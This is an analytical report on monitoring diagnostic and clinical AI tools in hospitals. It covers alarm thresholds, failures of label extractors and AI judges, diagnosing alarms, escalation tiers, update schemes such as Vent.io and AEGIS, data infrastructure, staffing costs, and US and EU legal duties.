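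The clinical argument has to start with what happens to patients. If the AI's miss rate doubles, it misses ten more bleeds a month. Suppose that radiologists overlook 40% of the AI's misses, as in the earlier example. Four more patients a month then leave with an unreported bleed. The delay determines how many patients this affects before the alarm:

| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI misses before the alarm | 5.3 | 9.7 |
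| Extra unreported bleeds before the alarm | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| False alarms a year | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The lower threshold prevents about two unreported bleeds each time the AI deteriorates, but it leads to 1.7 extra investigations a year. That seems worthwhile if an investigation takes a few days of staff time and deterioration is likely every year or two, but not if every alarm leads the hospital to switch off a tool that helps patients. The choice also depends on how the hospital uses the AI. A radiologist who reads every scan will catch some of the AI's misses, but nobody will catch them if the AI reports normal films on its own.

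Neuburger and colleagues recommend long intervals between false alarms for figures that a hospital publishes, because a false alarm about deaths can damage reputations. They accept more false alarms for internal checks. This suggests that a hospital could use a low threshold to prompt a quick look at recent cases and a higher one for anything that would interrupt the service.

The manufacturer should not set the thresholds alone, because it has a commercial reason to prefer few alarms. Feng, Phillips and colleagues propose a hospital unit in which clinicians, administrators, IT staff and statisticians work with the model's developers and regulators. Clinicians can judge the harm from a missed bleed, and statisticians can turn that judgement into a threshold. The unit needs to record its thresholds before monitoring starts, because loosening a threshold is tempting just after the AI has crossed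 it.

### Alarms on the monitor itself

The monitor itself can also fail. If the label extractor stopped recognising bleeds, the CUSUM for missed bleeds would stay flat, because it changes only when the log contains a bleed, and staff could mistake this for good performance. A simple alarm on the number of "bleed" labels would find the fault quickly. The example hospital normally gets 114 of these labels a month, or 3.8 a day, so two consecutive days without any would occur by chance only once every five or six years.

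A partial failure is harder to recognise. If an update lowered the extractor's specificity from 99% to 97%, it would produce 57 false "bleed" labels a month instead of 19, and the AI's apparent sensitivity would fall from 76% to 58%. A genuine fall in the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 80% would lower the apparent figure by about half as much. The performance chart would raise an alarm, and staff would probably start by looking for a fault in the AI.

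*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, by Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem for AI judges, models that grade another AI's output against written criteria. The paper is mainly about clinical notes drafted by AI, but a label extractor has a similar role in monitoring, since the hospital relies on its answers to grade the diagnostic AI. In one audit cited in the paper, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

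Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians regularly audit a sample of cases and that the hospital run a risk-adjusted CUSUM or a sequential probability-ratio test on how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. The probability-ratio test compares the evidence for two possible error rates as each case arrives, much as a CUSUM does. When disagreement crosses the threshold, staff should review the AI, the judge, its criteria and the mix of cases, because a change in any of them could be responsible. They have not tested how quickly this method would detect a failing judge.

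Li's method distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the system it grades. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of cases, and the current judge then repeatedly grades cases from this set. Because the cases never change, any shift in its answers must come from the judge. If the alarm on the fixed set comes before the main alarm or soon after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. In Li's tests, it identified a silent change of model version in all 60 runs and a stricter instruction in 110 of 120. However, if the judge and the monitored system deteriorate together, the method attributes the change only to the judge, so a hospital that relied on it could miss a real fault in its AI.

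For the head CT service, the fixed set would be old reports with agreed labels, most of them negative, because false "bleed" labels do the most damage. If specificity fell from 99% to 97%, the number of errors among 1,000 negative reports would rise from about 10 to about 30. People need to label the reports only once, and re-running the extractor on them takes little effort. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that fixed cases cannot show whether a judge is still reliable on current patients, so the hospital also needs clinicians to check recent reports, including some that the extractor labelled negative.

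## From an alarm to a decision about the model

An alarm tells staff that a statistic has moved, and they still have to find out why. Suppose that the example hospital's apparent sensitivity, normally about 76% because of the label extractor's errors, drops sharply one month. Several changes could cause that, and two other monthly counts help to tell them apart:

| What changed | AI flags | "Bleed" labels | Apparent sensitivity |
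|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 185 | 114 | 76% |
| Extractor's specificity falls from 99% to 97% | 185 | 152 | 58% |
| Prevalence falls from 5% to 2% | 134 | 58 | 61% |
| Faint bleeds rise from one in six to one in three | 179 | 114 | 71% |
| AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 175 | 114 | 67% |

The extractor fault and the fall in prevalence can be distinguished because they change the number of labels. The last two rows look alike because a difference of four flags could easily arise by chance. It makes sense to do the checks that take minutes before reading scans. Any apparent miss that could still affect a patient's treatment should go to a radiologist at once, whatever the cause.

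### The data feed and the label extractor

Staff first compare each site's counts of completed AI runs and matched reports with its usual counts. A gap at one site suggests a problem with the data feed. They should also open a few recent scans as the AI received them, because a run can finish normally on an incomplete scan.

To test the extractor, they re-run it on the fixed set of old reports with agreed labels. Someone also reads 20 of the reports behind the month's apparent misses and counts the extractor errors, which are reports that don't describe a bleed. In an ordinary month, about 13 of the 20 are extractor errors. That number rises to about 17 if the extractor's specificity has fallen to 97%, and drops to about 10 if the AI's sensitivity has fallen to 80%. A sample of 20 is therefore better for telling the two faults apart than for telling either from an ordinary month.

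### A new version or a changed scanner

If the feed and the extractor work, the next step is to check the software versions and scanners recorded in the log. A fault that began on the day of an update and affects only one machine probably comes from that machine. If there were 20 missed bleeds in a month across two equally busy scanners, a fault on one scanner would give roughly 15 misses there and 5 on the other, while an update to the AI would give about 10 on each.

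Running the old and new versions of the AI on the same scans is a better test, because differences between patients then cannot explain the result. Departments can also use the Royal College of Radiologists' registry to find others that use the same product. If those departments installed the same version and saw no change, the cause is more likely to be local.

### Harder patients or a weaker model

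A change in case mix often shows up in patients' ages, their referral sources or the share of positive labels. But the new clinic for older patients with minor falls, described earlier, changed how visible the bleeds were, but not their number. Experts have to look at the scans to recognise that kind of change.

In that example, the AI missed 4% of obvious bleeds and 40% of faint ones. The most useful number is how many obvious bleeds it now misses:

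| | Obvious bleeds missed | Faint bleeds missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| More faint bleeds, same AI | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Same patients, AI worse at both types | 9 | 11 | 20 |

(The last row assumes that the odds of a miss have risen by the same factor for both types.) The experts should grade the missed bleeds mixed in with bleeds that the AI found, because a reader who knows that the AI missed a bleed may be inclined to call it faint. The experts may also find that the department's reports have begun to count old, resolving blood as a bleed, in which case neither the patients nor the AI has changed.

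If none of this explains the alarm, staff may conclude that the model has become worse. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm explains in an article on the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval and do not learn from new data. A locked model should give the same answers today as it gave last year on the same scans, which the hospital can check by re-running some stored scans. Different answers point to an unrecorded change in the software or the computer it runs on, which the vendor can reverse. Identical answers mean either that the model now suits its patients or images less well, which reinstalling it will not fix, or that the alarm was false. Staff have to use the experts' findings to decide which explanation is right.

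### What each response does to patients

Staff often have to act before they know the cause, and doing nothing for the time being is also a choice.

| Response | When it fits | What happens to patients meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The evidence is weak and the possible harm small | Any real fault continues |
| Warn users | Staff suspect a fault but have not confirmed it | Radiologists may catch more of the AI's misses, but may also distrust its correct flags |
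| Change the cut-off | The AI still ranks patients well | One type of error becomes rarer and the other more common |
| Restrict use | The fault affects one scanner or patient group | Those patients get an ordinary reading and the rest keep the AI |
| Suspend | Serious harm is likely and the cause is unknown | Everyone loses the AI's correct findings |
| Return to an earlier version | An update to the AI caused the fault | The old performance returns, with the old version's weaknesses |
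| Retrain | Patients or images have changed for good | Nothing improves until a new version passes its tests |

Waiting for better data is riskier than it seems. If the AI's misses have doubled and radiologists overlook 40% of the bleeds it misses, each extra week leaves about one more patient with an unreported bleed.

Suspending the AI can also harm patients, depending on how well radiologists read without it. Suppose they would overlook 6 of the month's 100 bleeds on their own. With the AI at 90% sensitivity, they overlook 4, so the AI helps. At 80%, they overlook 8, so patients would be better off without it. The break-even point is 85%. This calculation leaves out the time that triage saves, and it assumes that radiologists who have relied on the AI for a year would immediately go back to reading as they did before.

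Warning radiologists about a fault in an AI can lower its apparent sensitivity even when its true sensitivity hasn't changed. Suppose the AI detects 80 of 100 true cases and label extraction is perfect. If radiologists overlook 4 of the AI's 20 misses after the warning instead of 8, its apparent sensitivity falls from 87% to 83%. The figure falls because radiologists are catching more of the AI's misses, which improves care, but staff who forget this may conclude that the fault is spreading.

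Changing the cut-off works well when only the balance between the two kinds of error has shifted, as in the London breast-screening trial, where the AUC was still 0.98. If the AUC has fallen too, a lower cut-off will find the missed bleeds but will also cause many more false alarms than before. The logged scores show which of the two has happened.

### Who may decide what

Venugopal and colleagues combine alarm thresholds with tiered escalation and root cause analysis, which is meant to distinguish an algorithm that has got worse from a fault in the data or in the connections between systems. Tiered escalation sends small or brief breaches to someone with limited powers and larger or unexplained ones to people who can stop the tool. This is part of "human on the loop" oversight, in which people supervise the AI and step in when necessary instead of verifying every result. When labels arrive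 late, Venugopal and colleagues also use the AI's uncertainty to decide which cases people should review first.

In the scanner update example described earlier, staff limited the rollback to the affected part of the system and retested before switching the paused AI triage tool back on. Where radiologists read every scan anyway, pausing such a tool changes the reading order but leaves no scan unread, so an early pause is easier to justify.

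The Royal College of Radiologists leaves the triggers for escalation to each department and lists enhanced monitoring, additional sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses. It wants one named person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director. At the example hospital, the tiers could be:

| Trigger | Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM passes 3 | Person responsible for monitoring | Check the feed, extractor and versions; watch |
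| CUSUM passes 5, or no cause found within a week | Lead radiologist and medical physicist, with the vendor | Order extra expert review; warn users; restrict use |
| Experts confirm a harmful fault or cannot rule one out | Clinical director | Suspend the AI; return to an earlier version; approve a repair |

Staff have to be able to skip the lower tiers when an event is serious. If the AI stops flagging anything on a Friday night, for example, someone on duty needs the authority to switch it off before Monday.

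### Case studies from the Royal College

A case study in the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance shows how an alarm could arise without an automatic chart. It is an example protocol, with illustrative results, for auditing an AI that looks for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. The department first runs the AI silently and later repeats the audit in live use. Auditors compare the AI's answers with the radiology reports and check whether emergency doctors had written down the collapsed lung before the report arrived. The College gives the rise in disagreement from 3% to 8%, mentioned earlier, as an example of a result that should prompt a closer look.

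The silent phase also yields an "enhanced detection rate", the share of all confirmed cases that the report missed and the AI flagged. If the AI alone had found 3 of 50 confirmed cases, the rate would be 6%. A department can later use this rate to estimate how many diagnoses it might lose by suspending the AI. The College accepts that an audit meant only to detect change can skip full expert review if the method stays the same. This is reasonable for a first warning, but radiologists may disagree with the AI less as they come to rely on it more, even if the audit method hasn't changed.

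Two more case studies concern software updates. In the mammography case described earlier, the clinical team noticed that the AI's recall rate had jumped to nearly half of all examinations. An analysis traced the jump to changes in contrast and image processing. After recalibration for the new software version, the recall rate returned to the expected level, and sensitivity remained high both for cancers found at screening and for those that appeared between screening rounds.

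In the lung-nodule case, staff noticed discrepancies in the number and size of nodules shortly after an update to the AI and ran the internal audit that compared the two versions. The audit showed that the update had changed the AI's answers, but only an independent measurement of the nodules could show which version was right. The College concludes that AI tools need recalibration after updates, but it does not report what the department did with this tool.

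The College also describes a case of an AI used outside its intended population. A hospital used a triage AI to move abnormal head CTs to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. During a busy shift, a child with a bleed inside the skull had a scan, but the tool was not approved for children and did not move the scan up. The radiographer had seen the abnormality but told nobody, assuming that the AI would prioritise the scan. The radiologist found the bleed several hours later. The College labels the case hypothetical but also refers to an anonymised clinical example, so it is unclear how much of it happened.

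The department reported the event and discussed it at governance meetings. It kept the AI for adults and changed the reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list. No alarm threshold would have caught this event, since the AI's performance on adults had not changed and one child hardly affects any statistic. Retraining would not have fixed the problem quickly. The problem was how staff used the tool, and it may be common, because the College cites research in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

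Cases like this need a review of the whole chain of events. For the child's scan, a review of the AI alone would have missed the radiographer's assumption. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the meetings in which doctors discuss deaths and complications. It proposes that people from several professions review errors and near misses without assigning blame, including events where the AI's role is plausible but uncertain. Each review should end with a corrective action, a person responsible for it, a deadline and a follow-up plan.

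### Vent.io: one limit and an automatic repair

Some teams decide before deployment what result will trigger an update and what tests the new version has to pass. In the United States, a manufacturer can set out these decisions in a predetermined change control plan, which lets it make changes that the FDA has approved in advance.

*Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model* (Lam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a plan for Vent.io, a neural network that predicts up to 24 hours ahead which intensive-care patients will need a ventilator. The team calculates the model's AUC over a rolling month. If the AUC falls below 0.85, the plan is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the previous four months of data. A new hospital first collects at least five months of its own data. If the AUC there is too low, the team fine-tunes the model on 80% of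 the data and tests it on the other 20%. The hospital may use the fine-tuned model only if its AUC on that test exceeds 0.85.

In January 2024, Vent.io ran silently at two hospitals of the University of California San Diego and reached an AUC of 0.908, so the team did not change the model. To imitate a new hospital, the team tested it on 35,534 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records, and the AUC was 0.73. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.873, and a quarter of the available training data was enough for the model to pass.

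The January result is weaker evidence than it looks because only 16 of the 276 patients needed a ventilator. A rough calculation that treats each stay as one observation gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.05. With that error, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC below 0.85 in about one month in six, and the plan would lead to changes in a model that had nothing wrong with it.

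A labelling problem, which fine-tuning should not correct, may also have contributed to the low AUC on the outside data. In MIMIC-IV, 15.4% of stays involved a ventilator, compared with 5.1% in San Diego. Lam and colleagues think this is probably because the database lacks ventilation records from other wards, so they could not exclude patients who were already on a ventilator on arrival. A rule that triggers retraining whenever the AUC is low skips the first step of triage, and the new model may learn patterns caused by missing records.

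### AEGIS: four decisions and a separate alarm

Vent.io's rule covers one model and one measure. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general scheme for checking, each time new data arrive, whether a new version may replace the old one and whether the version in use is still safe. The team, based at the Karolinska Institute, posted a preprint in March and published the paper in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. According to Newsbeast, the scheme supports decisions that remain with the manufacturer and regulators.

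AEGIS keeps a "Golden" set of patients that nobody may use for training or tuning. Every new version takes its test on this set. In the preprint's main example, a model that recognises sepsis from hospital records, the first rule that applies decides the outcome:

| Decision | Rule in the sepsis example |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version |
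| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or there are concerns about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

The alarm applies to the version in use, which the team tests on the newest batch of patients. It goes off if that version performs below the safety limit, if it performs clearly worse than it did on the Golden set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. A new version can therefore be approved while the old one sets off an alarm, which is a reason to replace the old one quickly. If the new version is rejected and the old one sets off an alarm, the hospital has no good version to install and has to restrict or suspend the model.

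The team used records of 20,336 patients from one hospital and set aside 4,067 as the Golden set. They trained 11 versions in turn, the last five on data chosen or corrupted to provoke particular decisions:

| Version | Latest data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First 8,134 patients | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0.922 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | Conditional approval | No |
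| 7 | 3,000 clean records | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 heavily distorted records | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 clean records | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.919 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Reject | Yes |

Version 10 missed more than half of the sepsis patients and still had an AUC of 0.912. A rule like Vent.io's, requiring only an AUC of at least 0.85, would have accepted it.

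Version 8 passed every check, according to the table of results, even though its sensitivity was 2.6 points below that of the first version. Version 7 had gone to clinical review for a drop of 2.1 points, so by the preprint's own rule version 8 should have gone there too. If sepsis is as common in the Golden set as in the first training data (8.8%), a drop of 2.1 points corresponds to only seven or eight patients.

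In this experiment, rejecting a version did not remove the data it was trained on. The 25,000 corrupted records stayed in the training pool and made up just over half of it, so the next version would have learned from them too. The general design calls for experts to check labels and hold back doubtful cases, and a hospital would need to enforce that step strictly.

A second example used real differences between patients. The model outlined brain tumours on MRI, and the team measured how well its outlines overlapped with those of experts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second version scored 0.673 on the 200 Golden patients, below the limit of 0.676, so the scheme rejected it. A gap of 0.003 is too small to matter clinically, and Afdideh and colleagues themselves recommend tests that allow for uncertainty when there are fewer than about 500 cases. They present both examples as a proof of concept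 with illustrative limits. The examples show that software can apply such rules, but not that the rules protect patients.

### Testing the repair on other data

The data that set off an alarm are a poor test of the repair, even if nobody used them for training. An alarm tends to follow an unusually bad period, which is partly due to chance. If an AI that usually misses about 10 bleeds a month misses 17 by bad luck, it will miss about 10 the next month without any change, and a software patch that does nothing will appear to have worked.

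Using the same cases to choose the repair makes this worse. If staff choose a cut-off because it catches 90 of last month's 100 bleeds, it fits that month's patients and will probably catch a smaller share of next month's bleeds. Holding back 20% of the data for testing, as in the Vent.io plan, deals with this, but the held-back cases still come from the same months, scanners and label source as the rest. If the labels are consistently wrong, the repaired model can score well by repeating the error. The plan does not describe such a test for a hospital that already uses Vent.io, where monthly monitoring resumes after fine-tuning.

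A fixed set like AEGIS's can reveal whether a repair has damaged performance on earlier patients, a known risk when a model trains mainly on new ones. But the set becomes less representative of current patients over time. All the Golden patients in the sepsis example came from the first hospital, so a version could pass while doing badly at the second. Teams that keep submitting versions until one passes will also eventually approve one that passes by chance.

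At the example hospital, a model repaired to work with a new scanner would need to pass tests on stored scans from the old scanner, on expert-checked scans from the new one that were not used in the repair, and on scans from patients who arrive afterwards. For the third test, the hospital can run the repaired model silently. If the model's true sensitivity is 90%, the hospital needs about 280 bleeds for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 85%, and collecting them takes nearly three months. Most hospitals will not want to wait that long, so they may start using the repaired model after the first two tests, with a lower alarm threshold and extra expert review until the third is complete.

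## Data systems, staff and legal duties

To compare an AI's output with answers established later, a hospital has to combine data from several computer systems, most of which were designed before the AI. It also needs staff to run the comparison, and the law requires very little of this work.

### The path of one scan

The head CT that an AI scores is in the picture archive (PACS), the report is in the radiology information system, and the patient's pathology results and discharge codes are in the electronic health record. The AI usually runs on its own platform.

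Christoph Wald, who led ACR's informatics commission, says in TechTarget's *Exploring ACR's AI quality assurance program for radiology* that a traditional PACS cannot easily show an AI result unless the hospital files it with the patient's images. He advises against filing results there, especially those from products cleared only to reorder the reading list, because their flags are not diagnoses. A hospital that follows this advice needs a separate feed that copies every AI result to the monitoring system. Without one, a flag may leave no lasting record.

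*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes how ACR's monitoring registry, Assess-AI, collects these data. Software called ACR Connect runs on a hospital server or in a private cloud. It receives AI results, reports and scan details through the standard formats for images (DICOM) and records (HL7 or FHIR), or from a folder of files. A matching service then pairs each prediction with its report. Because the report arrives hours later, the service has to hold unpaired predictions and try again.

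The date of the scan is the only protected patient information that ACR requires. Each site is responsible for removing the rest before sending the data, which it can preview. The preview matters most for free text, where a radiologist may have dictated a name.

The label extractor can run in the cloud or on a hospital's own computers. ACR sends the reports to commercial language models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, and says that neither Amazon nor the models' developers may use the reports. Flanders and colleagues ran a model on their own computers. Alwakeel and colleagues measured a speed of two minutes a report for a large Llama model. At that speed, the example hospital's 2,000 monthly reports would occupy one machine for 67 hours, so computing is a small part of the cost of this task.

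A secure store keeps the predictions, labels and version numbers. The hospital should keep the key to the patient codes separately. The chest X-ray monitor that Luis and colleagues tested deleted raw data after 30 days. That could be too short for the example hospital, where a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 takes 29 days on average to detect a doubled miss rate. The store would start deleting data from when the problem began at about the time of the alarm.

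The dashboard uses data from this store. ACR offers separate views for a single facility, all of an organisation's facilities and the whole registry, and staff can filter the results by scanner and software version. Coombs and colleagues suggest a monthly review. An alarm should also go straight to a named person, because it might otherwise go unseen for four weeks until the next review.

The dashboard sends discordant cases to a review worklist. ACR's version, the Forensics App, shows the reviewer the images, the report and the AI's answer together. This helps the reviewer find out why the report and the AI disagreed, but it is a poor way to measure error rates because the reviewer already knows both answers. The hospital needs a second worklist for its random audit, with both answers hidden.

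The last component is the audit trail, a record of who reviewed which case, who changed a threshold and what the hospital did after each alarm. Reviewers who change their minds should add an entry and leave the old one in place. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for ACR, say that such documentation demonstrates reasonable care, but it could equally show that a hospital ignored an alarm.

### What vendors keep back

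The hospital controls most of this path, but the vendor decides what the AI results feed contains. The bleed detector that Flanders and colleagues monitored, for example, sent only a yes-or-no message. Vendors also vary in how much they help with monitoring. One radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said the vendor had neither suggested a way to monitor its product nor set up a channel for feedback.

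| What the vendor keeps back | What the hospital can no longer do | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Calculate AUC, check the cut-off, or send near-misses to reviewers | Track the share of scans flagged |
| Version notices | Link a change in performance to an update | Re-run stored scans regularly and look for changed answers |
| Failed cases | Calculate sensitivity for all patients | Compare the number of scans sent with the number of answers received |

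Missing version notices may be the most harmful of these. Suppose an update lowers the example AI's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. With advance notice, the hospital could run both versions on 200 stored bleeds before the switch and see that the new version finds about 160, down from 180. Without notice, the hospital has to wait for the CUSUM alarm, and the AI will miss about ten extra bleeds before it goes off.

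The easiest time to ask for this information is before signing the contract. Coombs and colleagues advise hospitals to define when a vendor must announce an update and to keep a history of versions. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, wants suppliers to disclose whose data they used to develop and test a product, in something like a nutrition label. He also advises asking who else uses the device and whether their patients are comparable (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

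A hospital may have access to a product's scores without having the right to act on them. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting thresholds to local patients where necessary, but recalibrating a product only if the vendor supports it and the law permits it. If a product is built on another company's language model, its vendor may not know when that model changes. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has raised the possibility that manufacturers will need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

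Hospitals also withhold data. Two of the interviewed radiologists named information governance, the rules on sharing patient data, as an obstacle. A vendor that cannot see reports or outcomes can monitor little beyond its own product's output.

### Staff and money

The monthly review list worked out earlier for the example hospital takes about 22 hours of reading, or 264 hours a year, for a single AI product. If an hour of a radiologist's time costs $250, an assumed figure, that comes to $66,000 a year. By comparison, a practice with a dozen radiologists and up to five imaging locations pays ACR $1,750 to take part in Assess-AI, plus $500 once if it is new to ACR's registries. The largest practices pay $12,500. (The price list does not state whether these fees are yearly.)

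Coombs and colleagues say that staff time is concentrated at launch and around events such as scanner upgrades and new model versions, and that dashboards reduce the burden of manual audits over time. This is plausible for the technical work, but random audits need readers every month, even when nothing has changed, and dashboards do not reduce the reading time.

*AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. It also reports that most health systems lack both the staff and the funding to monitor comprehensively. One interviewed radiologist had done the monitoring voluntarily, without pay or recognised time.

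With ten products, the same review list would take 220 hours a month, more than one full-time radiologist works. Large health systems already have far more AI tools than that, although many are not diagnostic. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. Inova used to track them in Word documents and spreadsheets. Vendors sent performance reports, but each covered a single feature, so staff could not easily compare the features.

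Inova then spent about ten months developing a shared platform with a company called Signal 1. At first, its teams had to choose data connections and measures separately for each tool, and adding tools to the monitoring module took six to eight weeks. At that pace, about 20 tools would be waiting at any time. Inova and Signal 1 therefore agreed on standard sets of measures, which Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs. His estimate comes from a customer that helped build the product, and it describes how much set-up work the platform saves, not how many failing tools it catches.

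Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses for AI, about a third of them developed in-house. Its assurance lab, an independent team, tests the higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before deployment and monitors them afterwards. For a single tool, staff may have to map the clinical workflow, design the evaluation, run the tests and set up the monitoring. Mount Sinai is now trying Signal 1 on four very different technologies, including an imaging application, to see whether it can match the lab's existing process with less work. Six weeks into the project, Mount Sinai's digital chief, Robbie Freeman, told TechTarget that the full process could not yet be automated.

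IHI says no off-the-shelf tool can continuously track performance, break it down by patient group and detect drift as it occurs. Signal 1 and Assess-AI do some of this, but Inova spent ten months on joint development, which suggests that even a large health system cannot simply buy the rest. IHI and Mount Sinai both respond to the workload by reserving the closest monitoring for the tools that could do the most harm.

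### What a small hospital can do alone

A hospital with 100 head CTs a month can have an expert re-read every scan in about five hours a month, which is harder at larger hospitals. It then needs no label extractor or sampling weights. It can also keep a list of its AI tools and their versions, count the failed runs, and re-run a fixed set of stored scans after every update. Wald points out that practices without an IT team often cannot develop the custom software that larger departments write to handle AI results, but a spreadsheet is enough for these tasks.

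Monitoring is difficult because there are only about 60 bleeds a year. Even with perfect labels, an AI with a true sensitivity of 90% could easily have a measured sensitivity anywhere from 82% to 98% over a year. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would take an average of 19 months to detect a doubled miss rate.

Twenty such hospitals have 100 bleeds a month between them, so if they pooled their results they could detect the same change in about a month, provided that it affected all of them, as an update to the AI might. If a new scanner doubled the miss rate at only one hospital, the pooled rate would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. A registry is therefore best at finding faults in a product, and each hospital still has to look for local problems. One UK radiologist in the interview study suggested a middle course, in which regional imaging networks share expertise and help to create sets of test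 cases with agreed answers.

Assess-AI is the most developed registry of this kind. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists 12 uses the registry supports, including AI for bleeds inside the skull, lung clots, collapsed lungs, neck fractures and misplaced tubes. In ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics*, the commission's outgoing chair writes that the registry is "rapidly gaining traction" and that further uses are waiting for a site to start them. Neither article gives the number of participating sites.

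For each product, the registry compares a hospital's results with national figures and with those of similar facilities, matched by features such as region and trauma level. This helps separate local faults from shared ones. If agreement with the reports falls at every site on the same day, the cause could be an update to the AI or a change in ACR's label extractor, which all the sites share.

The registry's main measure is concordance, the share of scans on which the AI and the report agree. Like overall accuracy, concordance would rise slightly if the example AI stopped flagging anything. The dashboard also shows incidence, which should expose that failure, but noticing a subtler one would require a closer look at the positive cases. Comparison with other hospitals also cannot correct a bias that they all share, and concordance will rise at all of them if their radiologists come to rely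 on the same product.

The Royal College of Radiologists' registry in the UK is voluntary and, when the interview study appeared in 2025, did not collect performance data.

### How common monitoring is

Dolin and colleagues cite a figure that 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools have a plan for surveillance after deployment. This is a share of products and does not measure what hospitals do. Manufacturers may also follow up complaints without such a plan, or have one and not carry it out.

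*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national US sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. It also reports that 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so if both figures describe the same hospitals, at least 5.5% said they monitored AI but did not check its accuracy.

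Radiologists also report limited monitoring of AI. The interview study cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Ten of the 16 radiologists interviewed were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early evaluation. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company, already knew nine of the 16 and chose people interested in AI, so departments in general may monitor less.

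*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short post, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments but does not name the review. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. The review does not establish this, because a study published soon after launch may leave out arrangements that exist. Twelve studies are also too few to estimate how often hospitals in general lack such oversight.

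Because monitoring is sparse, staff don't know how often AI is wrong. ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Most of the AI tools involved were not diagnostic.

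### What the law requires and what is only advice

In the United States, most of the binding duties fall on manufacturers. The company press release *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* concerns radiology products in Class II, the medium-risk category, and lists the duties for that class as quality management, complaint handling, adverse-event reporting, recalls, registration and FDA audits. Complaints and adverse-event reports only capture problems that somebody notices. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) says in its comments to the FDA that failures in radiology AI may be silent, appearing as missed findings or delayed diagnoses while the device seems to work normally.

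US hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Hospitals that receive federal money also may not discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, which gives them a legal reason to check whether an AI performs worse for some patients. This can be hard to check because scan data record demographic details poorly, as one radiologist complained in an interview.

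Professional guidance recommends much more. The practice parameter that ACR approved in 2026 with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine covers a governance group, an inventory, local testing before deployment, monitoring for drift, and rules for when to stop using a tool. The parameter is advisory, but a lawyer might well cite it after an injury. Sites that follow similar practices can apply for ACR's recognition programme, ARCH-AI, in which they attest to their own arrangements.

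The FDA's latest steps add information but no new duties. Schabacker announced on 18 November 2026 that ECRI had a contract from the agency to study AI devices in hospital use. In December, ECRI (2026) said it would analyse 12 months of data from volunteer hospitals, publish a web-based monitoring tool with dashboards, and test selected devices in its own laboratory. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start after that, the full results cannot be ready before spring 2028. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the project will probably cover a small fraction of them. ECRI also accepts voluntary reports of AI errors and near misses, and shares its findings with the person who reported them.

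In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, according to National Law Review.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices for as long as the devices are in use, and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including some for the organisations that use them, but these duties had not begun to apply by the end of 2026.

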